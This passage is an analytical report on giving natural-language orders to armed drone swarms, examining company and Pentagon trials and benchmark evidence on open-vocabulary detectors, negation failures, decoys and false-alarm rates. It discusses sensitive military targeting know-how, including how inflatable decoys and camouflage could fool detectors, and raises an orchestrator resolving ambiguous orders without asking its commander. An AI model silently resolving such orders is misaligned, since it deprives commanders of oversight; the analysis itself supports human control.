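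Flaherty describes Fury as a vision-language-action model (VLA). That description doesn't quite fit the orchestrator, which reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in JSON, a structured text format, for the vehicle's existing software to carry out. A supervisor can read and stop these instructions, but may not be able to do the same with the output of a VLA running on the vehicles.

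The commander approves Fury's plan before the drones have found anything, so the approval covers a description of the target rather than a specific vehicle. Scout AI says a human operator stays "in the loop for supervision" throughout, which could mean that someone confirms the strike, or only that someone watches and can call it off. The release doesn't describe a separate approval for the strike.

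The company later made a stronger claim, reported in Intelligence Community News' *Scout AI raises $100M Series A funding*, that it had publicly demonstrated "a fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission executed by AI agents". This seems to be the same demonstration. If so, both descriptions can be accurate only if the mission required no human decision after the plan was approved. Most of the legal definitions would then cover the weapon, at least for orders 2 and 3.

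Fury also "tasks each asset in natural language", so the software writes orders of its own, which could make an investigator's work much easier. If a commander gave order 3, to stop the resupply across the bridge, and the orchestrator sent one drone the message "find and strike cargo lorries on the northern approach", that message would show that the software had supplied the target profile, and when. Flaherty reports that Scout AI's engineers review field tests with a tool that lines up spoken notes with video and vehicle data, so the company probably keeps records that could settle such questions. It could publish the commander's order, the approved plan and the messages to the drones alongside the video.

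An example on Scout AI's website is closer to order 3. In *Multi-Domain Embodied AI*, a user tells a ground robot, "G01, fix enemy forces along route Tango", and it replies, "Roger. Moving out. 12 minutes to Tango". To soldiers, "fix" means to keep an enemy from moving away, which a unit can do by firing, blocking the road or sometimes just being there. The reply confirms the route and arrival time but not which of these the robot will do, so it could reassure a commander who still doesn't know whether the robot will fire.

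### Language models that suggest and people who confirm

The British company BAE Systems has built a drone controller that uses language models. In *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025), the company reports live trials with several cheap, commercially available air and ground vehicles. An operator speaks or types an instruction, such as a request to search an area. Language models running at the edge turn it into commands, and separate machine-learning models recognise and classify objects. If they detect a possible threat, the software alerts the operator and suggests an action. The operator can confirm it, ask for more detail or give the vehicle another task.

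Confirmation therefore comes after detection, which suits orders 1 and 2. For order 3, the operator would also need to know why the software made its choice. BAE says that operators always have access to "the AI's decision making", but it doesn't explain what they see or whether they have time to read it.

The company describes other limits on the software:

- It can use only the functions that a vehicle already has and that someone has declared to it, such as take-off, search and hover.
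- It can't override geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a set area, or collision avoidance.
- It runs on a private network without internet access.

The first limit is useful, but what it prevents depends on which functions are on the list. A controller could release a weapon only if somebody had declared a weapon-release function. BAE doesn't describe any weapons in the trials, but it wants swarms that help armed forces "collect intelligence and deliver effect", and "effect" in military usage includes attack.

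The planned swarm would give the software more freedom. BAE Systems' *Innovators*, a report on the company's research, describes a design with an AI agent on each drone and another layer to coordinate them. If the swarm loses a drone, the others rearrange their search. The drones need human approval for actions beyond their "permission levels", so whoever sets those levels decides how much the operator must approve later. Permission to "deal with threats" is harder to check than permission to search, because it could cover the ferry, the lorries and much else without the swarm ever having to request more. Türkiye's reading of the UN text raises the same difficulty.

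BAE's accounts of its progress are not fully consistent. The 2025 article reports trials with multiple vehicles, but BAE Systems later refers to successful tests "on individual drones" the year before and presents swarming as work under way. In *Stop operating drones. Start commanding swarms* (2026), published that May, the company says it is already demonstrating coordinated behaviour across several air and ground systems. Perhaps the early trials used several vehicles without making them cooperate. None of these accounts gives success rates, so they establish little more than that the controller has worked on real vehicles.

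### The Pentagon's contest

The American Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge could produce better evidence, because one organiser is testing several companies. The Defense Innovation Unit opened it on 13 January 2026 and closed applications twelve days later. It chose competitors only before the first round, or "sprint", and a company must complete each sprint to enter the next. Companies that perform well can move straight to follow-on contracts.

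The Los Angeles Times reported that the first phase would involve only software, with live vehicles later, and quoted an example order from the Pentagon: "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east". (USVs are uncrewed surface vessels.) Anyone can check on a map whether the vessels moved as ordered. Later stages call for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", at which point an order may require the software to find or choose a target. Success in moving vessels would be little evidence that the software can do this.

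Several of the best-known AI companies have had some part in the contest, mostly according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg:

- OpenAI didn't submit a bid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported on 13 February that two of its partners had been selected, and that its technology would only translate voice commands.
- SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered as competitors, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*, which cites Bloomberg.
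- Google was among the successful applicants but told the government on 11 February that it was leaving. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Richman (2026), in *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms*, calls it an internal audit.
- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

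OpenAI's role is the best documented. The defence contractor Applied Intuition submitted one successful bid and would provide the interface and some digital commands. Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would supply the orchestration software that controls the drones. One person told Bloomberg that OpenAI would provide only the open-source version of its model, perhaps with help installing it.

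An open-source model runs on other people's computers, so its developer can't see each order that passes through it. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company would ensure that any use complied with its policies if a partner won. But the partners would decide which program receives the model's output and what that program may do with it, so the restriction to translation is mainly a promise about how other companies will build the system.

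According to the Los Angeles Times, some defence officials also thought it important to confine generative AI to translation and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Several people familiar with the contest worried about software that turns speech into operational decisions without a human in the loop. Order 3 leaves such a decision to the software, unlike the order to the boats.

The original reports described a six-month competition. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results on completion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that evaluators have looked at whether each entry reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. The Pentagon also wants operators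 to be able to "understand" the systems they control.

Those measures are sensible, but neither account mentions how often the software interpreted an order as the commander intended. An orchestrator could reduce workload by resolving ambiguities without asking the commander. If the published results give only workload and the number of vehicles integrated, readers won't be able to tell such an orchestrator from one that interpreted orders correctly.

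### Swarms without a documented language model

Many drone trials involve one operator and several machines, but this doesn't show that a language model connects them. At Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026, American troops launched four small drones, some carrying plastic explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone guided the other three, and the explosions were nearly simultaneous. A defence official said that a single operator had commanded the drones but, when asked about AI, didn't specify whether or how the drones had used it, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The trial is good evidence about coordinated explosive strikes but provides none about natural-language orders.

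In March 2026, Britain tried a more rigid way to pass on a commander's intent. At a trial in Texas, one operator used standardised digital messages to control sensors, uncrewed vehicles, target designators and ground-launched missiles. Dstl (2026), the British government's defence laboratory, calls the system Assured Intent Messaging. Ten teams from industry took part. A fixed set of messages can't express everything a commander might say, but its designers can test what each message makes a missile do. The trial also weakens the claim that mixed fleets need natural language, because a fixed set of messages can give them the common language they need and may be safer.

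A language model may still save training time, even if it only translates. BAE argues that armed forces can build drones faster than they can train people to fly them, and a soldier who can use ordinary speech needs less instruction than one who must learn a new set of menus.

Other British work shows how much preparation conventional target recognition takes. During a three-week swarm experiment in 2026, troops from Britain, Australia and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, shared images to train software that identifies battlefield objects. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called the job "a mammoth task", according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). The software needs thousands of images to identify objects reliably.

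Open-vocabulary detection could spare soldiers much of this work, but it also removes the step where a team sorting pictures of armoured vehicles would have had to decide how to classify ambulances.

Trials can also have more human supervision than real operations would. On 28 April 2026, near Usk in Wales, a consortium led by Applied Intuition's British subsidiary flew eight drones for the Ministry of Defence, with a human pilot standing by for each. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that the pilots were a safety requirement for the trial and wouldn't be there in a real operation. Humans would still decide on lethal force, but a test with a standby pilot for every drone is much more forgiving than one with a single operator for the whole swarm.

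Ukraine has used cooperating drones in combat. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a night operation with three drones running software from the company Swarmer. One drone scouted, identified the target and plotted a route, and the other two determined when to drop their munitions. Such use is still limited, and the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre told AFP that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase" (Kyiv Post, *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*).

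Swarmer's chief executive said that the operator first designates a search area and "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". This could mean that the operator waits until a drone has found something and then orders the attack, in which case a person has approved a particular target. It could also mean that the operator gives the whole instruction at the start, which would make it much like order 2, with an area and a profile but no later approval. Whether most legal definitions would cover the attack depends on which reading is correct. Neither reading requires a language model, because an order can leave a great deal open without being given in natural language.

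### The orders on record

The table lists the orders that these sources quote, including some that nobody is known to have given to a real machine. It classifies each order by whether it specifies one object, a class of objects or an effect. Two of the orders name no target.

| Order | Where it comes from | What it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mustang, fence in" | Spoken in Anduril's flight (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | No target | Little, because planners prepared the routine |
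| "Authorized, commit all" | Same flight | An object, the approaching aircraft | How the jets intercept it |
| "Mustang 11, engage!" | Same flight | An object, the aircraft in the request | The moment of firing |
| "Find the red vehicle" | Example of an order to Fury (New Atlas) | An object | Which red vehicle, if there are several |
| "G01, fix enemy forces along route Tango" | Example on a company website (Scout AI) | An effect, on a class | Who counts as the enemy, and whether to use force |
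| "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" | Pentagon's example for its contest (Los Angeles Times) | No target | The route |
| "Search the area for potential threats" | Example for a planned swarm (BAE Systems) | A class | What counts as a threat |
| "Sweep the area for casualties" | Example for the same swarm | A class | The search pattern |

Only the three Anduril orders come from a flight that a reporter describes watching. Two of them concern a target, and both answer a request about an aircraft the software had already singled out. Their precision comes from that request, since "engage" alone would be too vague.

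The table omits Fury's order because the company's release doesn't quote it. The release refers to "the target vehicle", so the order probably named one object, as order 1 does. But this is inferred from how the mission ended, and a broader order could have led to the same vehicle.

The two class orders are for searches, where a mistaken match may cause no more than a false alarm. They differ in that a camera can show a person lying on the ground, whereas "threat" is a judgement about what somebody may do next. A man carrying a long object could be a soldier with a launcher or a farmer with a pipe. If an armed system treated "threat" as a target profile, its operator would have supplied even less than the commander did in order 2.

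Only one of the quoted orders specifies a desired effect, and it comes from an advertisement. This matters for the question of loosely specified goals because the Pentagon lists "desired effects" first among the things commanders should be able to express. Companies and officials have publicly promoted such orders, but none of the quoted orders shows a machine carrying one out with a weapon.

### Failures, rehearsal and empty ranges

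A film of one successful strike gives very little evidence of how often the system fails. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a system that works only 5 per cent of the time. To show that the system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of missions, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row under the same conditions.

Selection makes this worse, because a company that films ten attempts with a system that works one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of at least one good film. Nothing suggests that Scout AI did this, but a video can't rule it out. Anduril had carried out more than 200 live flights and 40,000 simulations, which are a far better basis for estimating a failure rate. But Air & Space Forces Magazine doesn't report how many failed. The campaign also covered dozens of scenarios, so each may have had fewer than ten live flights.

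It is also hard to tell whether a demonstration shows a general ability or a rehearsed one. The magazine's reporter thought it impossible to know how much of Anduril's flight was pre-programmed. Scout AI says its demonstration ran "without scripted control", which presumably means that nobody had programmed the vehicles' movements in advance. The commander could still have practised the wording many times, and the engineers could have adjusted the model until that wording worked. Having a visitor write the order on the day would remove most of this doubt. It would be better still if the visitor phrased the same order in three different ways to see whether the drones went to the same vehicle.

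The vehicles on the test range matter as much as the wording of the order. If there is only one, the drone can strike the right target whatever the order said. A fair test of order 1 needs a second blue lorry somewhere else and a grey one beside the hangar. It also needs a run in which the right lorry has left, so that the correct result is no strike. Makers of promotional films have little reason to include such a run.

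Jamming would make it harder for operators to approve a system's actions. Companies promote onboard autonomy partly because an enemy may cut the link to the operator. Scout AI claims that Fury works with degraded communications, and BAE's swarm would transmit less to make it harder to detect. Anduril vice president Diem Salmon acknowledged that perfect GPS and communications are "not reality" and said the company would do more testing under degraded conditions as the software matured.

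If the link fails after the commander has approved a plan, the drone can abandon the attack or continue without anyone confirming the target. Always abandoning the attack leaves the final decision with a person but lets the enemy stop an attack by cutting the link. If the drone continues, the only human approval is the commander's earlier approval of a few words. None of the companies explains in its account which of these its system would do. Short digital messages like Dstl's might get an order through a poor connection, but a person needs a picture to recognise a lorry, and pictures take more bandwidth.

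Live-fire ranges exclude civilians for good reason, but this also removes the buses, cash vans and curious bystanders that make order 2 dangerous. A drone that hits the only armoured shape in an empty field has not had to distinguish it from anything else. Testers can fix this without using real people. Camp Blanding already had inflatable tanks, and adding an inflatable ambulance would have cost very little.

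## Benchmark tests of finding objects from a text description

Benchmark tests run software on pictures with known answers. The pictures can include any number of buses and ambulances, which a live-fire range lacks, so the tests can show what the software finds besides the object the user wanted. They cover only the recognition step, where software puts a box around an object and labels it. Errors in understanding a whole order arise earlier and need other experiments.

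### From a phrase to a box

Older detectors work from a fixed list of classes. Engineers collect labelled pictures of, say, twenty kinds of vehicle, and training gives each kind its own set of numbers inside the model. The detector can't detect a twenty-first kind until someone gathers more pictures and trains it again. The AUKUS troops needed thousands of images to do this.

Open-vocabulary detection replaces the list with a model that reads text. In its simplest form it has four steps:

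1. An image encoder turns each region of the picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
2. A text encoder turns the phrase into a vector of the same length.
3. The software computes how closely the two vectors point in the same direction.
4. If the result reaches a threshold, the software reports a detection.

The usual measure of direction is cosine similarity:

$$s(r,q)=\frac{v_r\cdot t_q}{\lVert v_r\rVert\,\lVert t_q\rVert},\qquad \text{detect if } s(r,q)\ge\tau$$

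Here $v_r$ is the vector for region $r$, $t_q$ is the vector for phrase $q$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Training on captioned pictures makes the vectors of matching pairs more similar. A fixed-list detector does much the same arithmetic, but it uses one learned vector per class in place of $t_q$. A text encoder can produce a vector for a new phrase immediately.

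*Modality-Aware Feature Matching in Visual and Vision-Language Applications* (2025) traces text-based object detection from early detectors that borrowed word vectors to later ones that learned from web-scale collections of images and text. CLIP, which matches whole images with captions, and the detectors OWL-ViT and Grounding DINO are part of that history, and researchers now use them mostly as baselines.

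A better guide to the present is Meta's SAM 3, which outlines every object in a picture that fits a short noun phrase. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, explain, the model mixes the phrase into the image data before it scores anything, and it splits the decision in two. One number, $p$, estimates whether the thing appears anywhere in the picture. Another, $d_i$, estimates whether candidate $i$ is an example of it, assuming that it does appear. The final score multiplies the two:

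$$s_i=\sigma(d_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and SAM 3 keeps candidates whose final score is at least 0.5. A candidate that scores 0.9 in a picture with a presence score of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so SAM 3 discards it.

### The profile behind order 2

If a detector of this kind looks for the armoured vehicles in order 2, the sensor part of the target profile is the set of all image regions that score above the threshold:

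$$P(q,\tau,\theta)=\{\,r : s_\theta(r,q)\ge\tau\,\}$$

The commander supplies only the phrase $q$. An engineer has probably set the threshold $\tau$, and training produced the model's weights $\theta$. Changing "armoured vehicle" to "tank" changes the profile without retraining. A software update also changes it, even if the commander uses the same phrase, so approval of a phrase last month may not cover what the phrase matches today.

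Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, measured how much wording can matter. In a set of pictures that all contained transparent objects, SAM 3 accepted the prompt "glass" for 93 per cent and "see-through object" for 1 per cent. The model located the right region almost equally well for both phrases, but its low presence score for the second suppressed the detections. In all 18 pairs they tested, a plain noun did better than a descriptive phrase. The next version, SAM 3.1, behaved in nearly the same way across their tests.

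None of these tests compared "armoured vehicle" with "vehicle with armour plating", so how much wording affects detection for military phrases is unknown. But a commander who gets no detections may conclude that the area is empty when a different noun would have returned many.

### Accuracy from the ground and from the air

Progress on ordinary photographs has been fast. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a benchmark with many thousands of phrases, using a score that combines deciding whether the object is in the picture and outlining it correctly. SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, against 24.6 for the strongest older detector and an estimated 72.8 for people. People score well below 100 partly because they disagree about phrases such as "large circular shape". Rare objects are not necessarily harder to find. *VL-DINO* (2026), a later detector, scored 41.8 on the rare categories of a standard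 test and 40.2 on the whole test.

Drones, however, usually see objects from above, where features such as a car's wheels are hidden. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors, all older than SAM 3, on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. None had extra training on such images. The best, OWLv2, found 21,408 of the objects (about 25%). It also produced 47,058 false detections, about 2.2 for every correct one.

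Some of these errors come from the categories, which overlap: "vehicle", "passenger car" and "small car" all appear on the list. A weapon with order 2 would search for one phrase and wouldn't face that confusion. Tsourveloudis tested this too, by giving Grounding DINO different prompts for the same pictures:

| Prompt given to Grounding DINO | Correct detections | False detections |
|---|---|---|
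| All 80 category names at once | 218 | 1,748 |
| Only the categories in the picture, together | 2,650 | 1,151 |
| The same categories, one at a time | 3,409 | 2,233 |
| The same categories, with synonyms added | 2,244 | 1,327 |
| The same categories, each after "Aerial view of" | 2,014 | 160 |

Shortening the list of category names helped greatly, but the detector still found under 4 per cent of the objects when given one name at a time. The results in that row also overstate the detector's performance, because Tsourveloudis asked only for categories that he knew were in the picture. A drone may be searching an empty field, where every box the detector draws is a false alarm.

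*Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) tested SAM 3 on overhead images without retraining it, using text and visual prompts on three datasets, one each for classification, detection and segmentation. The test included image patches with nothing to find, which a drone's video would often contain. *Prompt-Calibrated SAM 3 for Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation* (2026) used a second model to prepare better prompts for each of eight datasets, which raised the average overlap with the correct regions from 52.2 to 56.1 per cent. The calibrated system scored 73.4 per cent on one dataset and 29.5 on another, iSAID, so a good result over one landscape is weak evidence of a good result over another. The second model also prepared the prompts in advance, not while an operator waited for an answer.

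Order 3, to resupply across a bridge tonight, would probably depend on a thermal camera. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 struggles with specialised concepts such as types of aircraft, especially in unusual imagery such as thermal. Training it on ten examples raised its score on a collection of specialised datasets from 15.2 to 36.5. An armed force could train it this way for its thermal cameras and likely targets, but engineers would then be preparing particular classes in advance, as they did with the older detectors.

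Public tests on military vehicles are scarce. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, note that training sets often contain few such vehicles. Large vision-language models could recognise unfamiliar objects but were poor at locating them in the scene, so the researchers paired the models with a detector that supplies bounding boxes. This is sensible, but it still depends on the detector finding the vehicle.

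### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

Even with a much better detector, most detections can be false if targets are rare. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that drones with order 2 look at 10,000 objects in the area, of which 20 are armoured vehicles the commander would want to attack. The detector finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly accepts 0.5 per cent of everything else.

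- Correct detections: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False detections: 9,980 × 0.005 ≈ 50
- Share of detections that are correct: 18 ÷ 68 ≈ 26 per cent

About three in four of this detector's detections would be wrong, even though a company could truthfully advertise it as 99.5 per cent accurate on non-targets. If the enemy has only two armoured vehicles in the area, the expected number of correct detections falls to 1.8, while the number of false ones stays at about 50. Order 2 sets no limit on the number of strikes, so a weapon that attacked every detection would hit the false ones too.

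Limiting the search area reduces false alarms even without better software. Order 1 restricts the search to the ground beside the north hangar, where there may be 30 objects, so the same false-alarm rate gives about 0.15 false detections. Halving the area roughly halves the false alarms, which supports Article 36's emphasis on control over area and duration.

Looking at an object more than once also helps, but less. In video, SAM 3 can wait for about half a second and drop a new object unless the detector has matched it in at least half of the frames in that time. This removes false detections that come and go, but not a tractor that looks like an armoured vehicle in every frame, because errors in successive frames aren't independent.

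The example also shows why reported error rates need careful reading. Tsourveloudis reports a "false positive rate" of 69 per cent for OWLv2, meaning that 69 per cent of its detections were wrong, whereas the 0.5 per cent above is the share of non-targets that the detector accepts. The share of detections that are wrong depends on how common the targets are, so a detector can look much safer in a test where most pictures contain a target than it would be over a town with two tanks in it.

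### When the object isn't there

A detector that always marks its best candidate will mark an ordinary vehicle when asked to find an armoured one in a car park that has none. Developers counter this by training the model with prompts for objects that are absent but would fit the scene. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) used prompts such as "segment the wine glass" for a dinner table without one. Before this training, the model marked plausible but wrong regions; afterwards, it marked nothing. In smaller training runs of SAM 3, Carion and colleagues found that using 30 misleading phrases per picture raised the model's score for deciding whether an object was present from 0.44 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

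For order 2, the most useful misleading examples would be armoured ambulances and cash vans. But training on such examples only makes a model better at applying a distinction that a person has already made, and the commander who gave order 2 hasn't made it.

The most relevant test of SAM 3 on misleading objects is CAFE, a benchmark by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*. They used image-editing software to alter one object or its surroundings in each of 2,146 pictures, then prompted models with a name that the edit made tempting but false. SAM 3 accepted 21.2 per cent of the false names overall, but the rate varied greatly with the kind of edit:

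- It accepted 10.3 per cent after a change of surface pattern, such as "giraffe" for a suitcase with giraffe markings.
- It accepted 7.9 per cent after a change of surroundings, such as "polar bear" for a teddy bear in snow.
- It accepted 66.3 per cent after a change of material that kept the shape, such as "real airplane" for a cloud shaped like one.

In 37.8 per cent of the material changes, SAM 3 accepted the false name and failed to find the object under its true name. An inflatable tank has the shape of a real one but a different material, so these results suggest that such decoys could often fool a detector, although the benchmark didn't use real decoys. The rates don't carry over directly to a battlefield. The researchers generated 48,423 edits and kept only the 4.4 per cent that people judged convincing and clear, so the pictures are deliberately hard. Each picture also has only one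 altered object, with no genuine example beside it for comparison.

Liang and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 check SAM 3's answers. The overall false acceptance rate fell to 13.5 per cent, and the rate for changes of material fell to 29.2 per cent, but the rate for changes of surroundings rose from 7.9 to 12.0 per cent. A second model is therefore worth having, although it adds some errors. A drone that has lost its link may also be unable to reach a model as large as GPT-5.5.

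### "But not ambulances"

A commander might amend order 2 to "any armoured vehicle, but not ambulances". Vision-language models handle the word "not" poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples that includes multiple-choice questions about what a picture does and doesn't contain. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose the right description 82 per cent of the time when that description stated what was in the picture, but only 3 per cent when it stated what wasn't. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25 per cent, so CLIP was systematically favouring wrong answers. Larger models of the same kind did no better.

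CLIP is an old model, and NegBench tested it on matching captions rather than finding objects. *What "Not" to Detect* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in detectors. Standard models could draw identical boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". This is partly because negation is rare in the training text, with negation words making up only about 0.08 per cent of one large collection of captions. On a negation test, Grounding DINO accepted 63.2 per cent of the descriptions it should have rejected. Training on captions rich in negation, along with a change that binds "not" to the word after it, lowered this to 44.1 per cent.

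Later work hasn't closed the gap. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mastering Negation*, found that grounding models still often struggle with negative descriptions, and *Bi-MCQ* (2026) judged the problem unresolved after several attempted fixes. Larger models may help. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on question answering and found that performance falls and then recovers as models grow, but the models large enough to recover are also the least likely to fit on a drone.

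SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases with one or two attributes, so its prompts can't include the word. Users can instead mark examples of things to exclude. Carion and colleagues found that three corrections within the same picture, some of them exclusions, raised its score by 21.6 points. But *CASE* (2026) found that SAM 3 didn't consistently treat exclusions taken from other pictures as limits on the concept. Order 2 is closer to this second case, because a commander can't mark the ambulance in a picture the drone hasn't taken yet.

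A programmer could avoid using negation in the description by running two searches, one for armoured vehicles and one for ambulances, and removing anything that appears in both. This is probably the best available method, since ordinary code handles the "not" and a tester can measure each search separately. A missed detection usually means that the weapon overlooks a target, but if the ambulance search misses an ambulance that the other search has mistaken for an armoured vehicle, the weapon treats it as a target. OWLv2 missed three-quarters of the objects in the aerial test, which would make it too unreliable for this safeguard.

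### Categories that a picture doesn't show

International humanitarian law protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. If an operator typed "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities" into a detector, it would return a score for every person in view, because it can convert any phrase into a vector. The score would measure how closely each person resembles the pictures the detector associates with those words, probably pictures of people with weapons.

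Direct participation depends on what a person is doing, how the act relates to the fighting and whether the act is still going on. A man carrying a rifle along a track may be guarding sheep or walking to an ambush. If the two men look the same in the picture, a detector that uses only the picture and the phrase must give them the same score, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. Better cameras wouldn't change this. Carion and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which a phrase such as "brand identity" may not correspond to anything one can point to in an image.

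Human soldiers also judge by sight and make mistakes, but they can watch for an hour, ask a local unit or use intelligence about who lives nearby. A machine with access to the same information might narrow the gap, so the argument applies only to treating such categories as visual classes. Some legal categories do have visible markers. The red cross on an ambulance is there so that people can recognise a protected vehicle at a distance, and a detector can look for it.

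The same limit applies to objects that become military objectives only through their use, such as the lorries in orders 1 and 3. A lorry carrying shells may look exactly like one carrying flour. *CASE* reports that SAM 3 handles several things inconsistently, including groups defined by function.

### Can words narrow a profile?

Defenders of text-based targeting can point out that the older profiles, based on weight or engine heat, were crude. A phrase such as "tracked vehicle with a gun turret" excludes buses, cash vans and most ambulances, so using it instead of a heat profile could spare many people. A commander can also adapt the phrase to the enemy's equipment.

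The aerial test gives this argument some support. Putting "Aerial view of" before each category cut Grounding DINO's false detections by 93 per cent, from 2,233 to 160, and its correct ones by 41 per cent. For a weapon, that may well be a good exchange. However, Tsourveloudis had added the words to help the model find more objects, and it found fewer. A commander who adds words to make an order safer can't assume that they will affect the model as they would a soldier.

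Attributes are a particular weakness. *CASE* found that the model follows an object's category more strongly than its stated attribute. For order 1, the model may give "lorry" more weight than "blue" and could accept a grey lorry beside the hangar as a match. Longer descriptions are also harder to match. When Carion and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro use SAM 3 as a tool to handle complex phrases, the system scored 53.8 on short descriptions and 37.7 on long ones.

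Words can therefore narrow a profile if someone has tested them on the model in use with pictures of the things they should exclude. This favours a fixed list of tested phrases over free-form wording.

### Camouflage, small computers and the cost of an error

Benchmarks usually contain objects that nobody tried to hide. Wu and colleagues also ran SAM 3 on pictures of camouflaged animals. Given the correct name of the animal, it reported a detection in 67 per cent of them, compared with a median of 99 per cent for ordinary named objects. With the prompt "camouflaged object", it reported a detection in only 2 per cent. Forcing the presence score to 1 recovered most of the missing regions, but with that setting a model can no longer report that an object is absent. The researchers trained an add-on that determines separately whether the object is present and where it is. It does much better,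 at least on the kinds of picture in these tests.

Camouflage reduces correct detections but not false ones, because the school buses mistaken for tanks are not camouflaged. In the earlier example, if camouflage cut the share of real targets found from 90 to 50 per cent, there would be 10 correct detections and still about 50 false ones. Lowering the threshold to recover the hidden tanks would also produce more false detections of buses.

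Most of the impressive results also come from large computers. SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and takes 30 milliseconds per picture on an H200, a processor built for data centres. Its developers used two H200s to track up to ten objects in live video. The smaller detectors in the aerial test, YOLO-World and YOLOE, had 60 and 26 million parameters and processed more than 50 pictures a second, but each found at most 2 per cent of the objects. Size doesn't fully explain these poor results, since one model as large as OWLv2 found only 7 per cent. Specialised training might also make a small model accurate enough to use. Still, a company that quotes SAM 3's accuracy should say whether SAM 3 itself runs on the drone.

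The usual scores also treat all errors of a given type alike. Mistakenly boxing a rock lowers the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, as much as mistakenly boxing an ambulance. A benchmark for order 2 would have to report mistaken detections of ambulances separately. It would also need long footage of ordinary traffic, filmed from the drone's flying height, so that testers could count false alarms per hour where there was nothing to attack.

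## Controlled tests of how models interpret ambiguous orders

Even if a detector finds every armoured vehicle in a picture, the model must still work out which of them the commander meant. To study how models interpret such orders, researchers give a model an order and a scene, change one or the other, and record what the model does. The scenes are mostly simulated cities, household rooms or written scenarios, and nothing in them is armed. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often a weapon would make them.

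### Six ways an order can go wrong

| What goes wrong | Example | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects fit the description | Order 1: two blue lorries stand beside the north hangar | "The one by the door or the one by the fence?" |
| A word is vague | Order 2: a police carrier has light armour | "Does a police carrier count?" |
| The commander leaves out a limit | Order 2: the drones have destroyed six vehicles and a seventh stops outside a school | "How many, and how close to buildings?" |
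| Instructions conflict | Order 3: another officer has told the same drones to keep the bridge open for an aid convoy | "Which order comes first?" |
| The software links a place name to the wrong place | Order 1: the map has the "north hangar" label on a different building | "Is this the building?", with a picture |
| Several plans would achieve the effect, and some are unlawful | Order 3: the drones could block the road, hit ammunition lorries or sink a ferry full of civilians | "Which of these do you intend?" |

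The commander could answer the question about police carriers before launch, if somebody thought to ask it. The question about the second lorry arises only after a drone has seen it, when the link may be down. The mislabelled hangar is harder still, because the drone sees one building with the right label and one blue lorry next to it, so nothing would prompt the software to ask. An exception such as "but not ambulances" would add another difficulty, because vision models have trouble with negation.

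The ferry example differs from the others because the commander's answer can't make every option acceptable. If the passengers are civilians and the ferry carries nothing military, sinking it is unlawful even if the commander wanted it sunk.

### What a human subordinate brings to a loose order

Armies have long given orders like order 3. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose the method. "Stop the enemy resupplying across the bridge tonight" would be a good order for an infantry captain, so a defender of natural-language tasking can fairly say that loose wording isn't a defect in itself.

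The order works for the captain because of things outside its wording. She has trained in the same doctrine as her colonel, and she knows that the rules of engagement apply although the order doesn't mention them. Before she leaves, she explains her plan to him so that he can correct it. She can radio him if she finds the bridge full of refugees. She must refuse a clearly unlawful order, and a court can try her for what she does.

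Programmers can put the rules of engagement into the model's instructions, and an orchestrator can show the commander its plan before launch, as Scout AI says its orchestrator does. But a court can't try an orchestrator, so responsibility stays with people, mainly the commander. This gives her a reason to issue narrower orders to a machine than to a captain.

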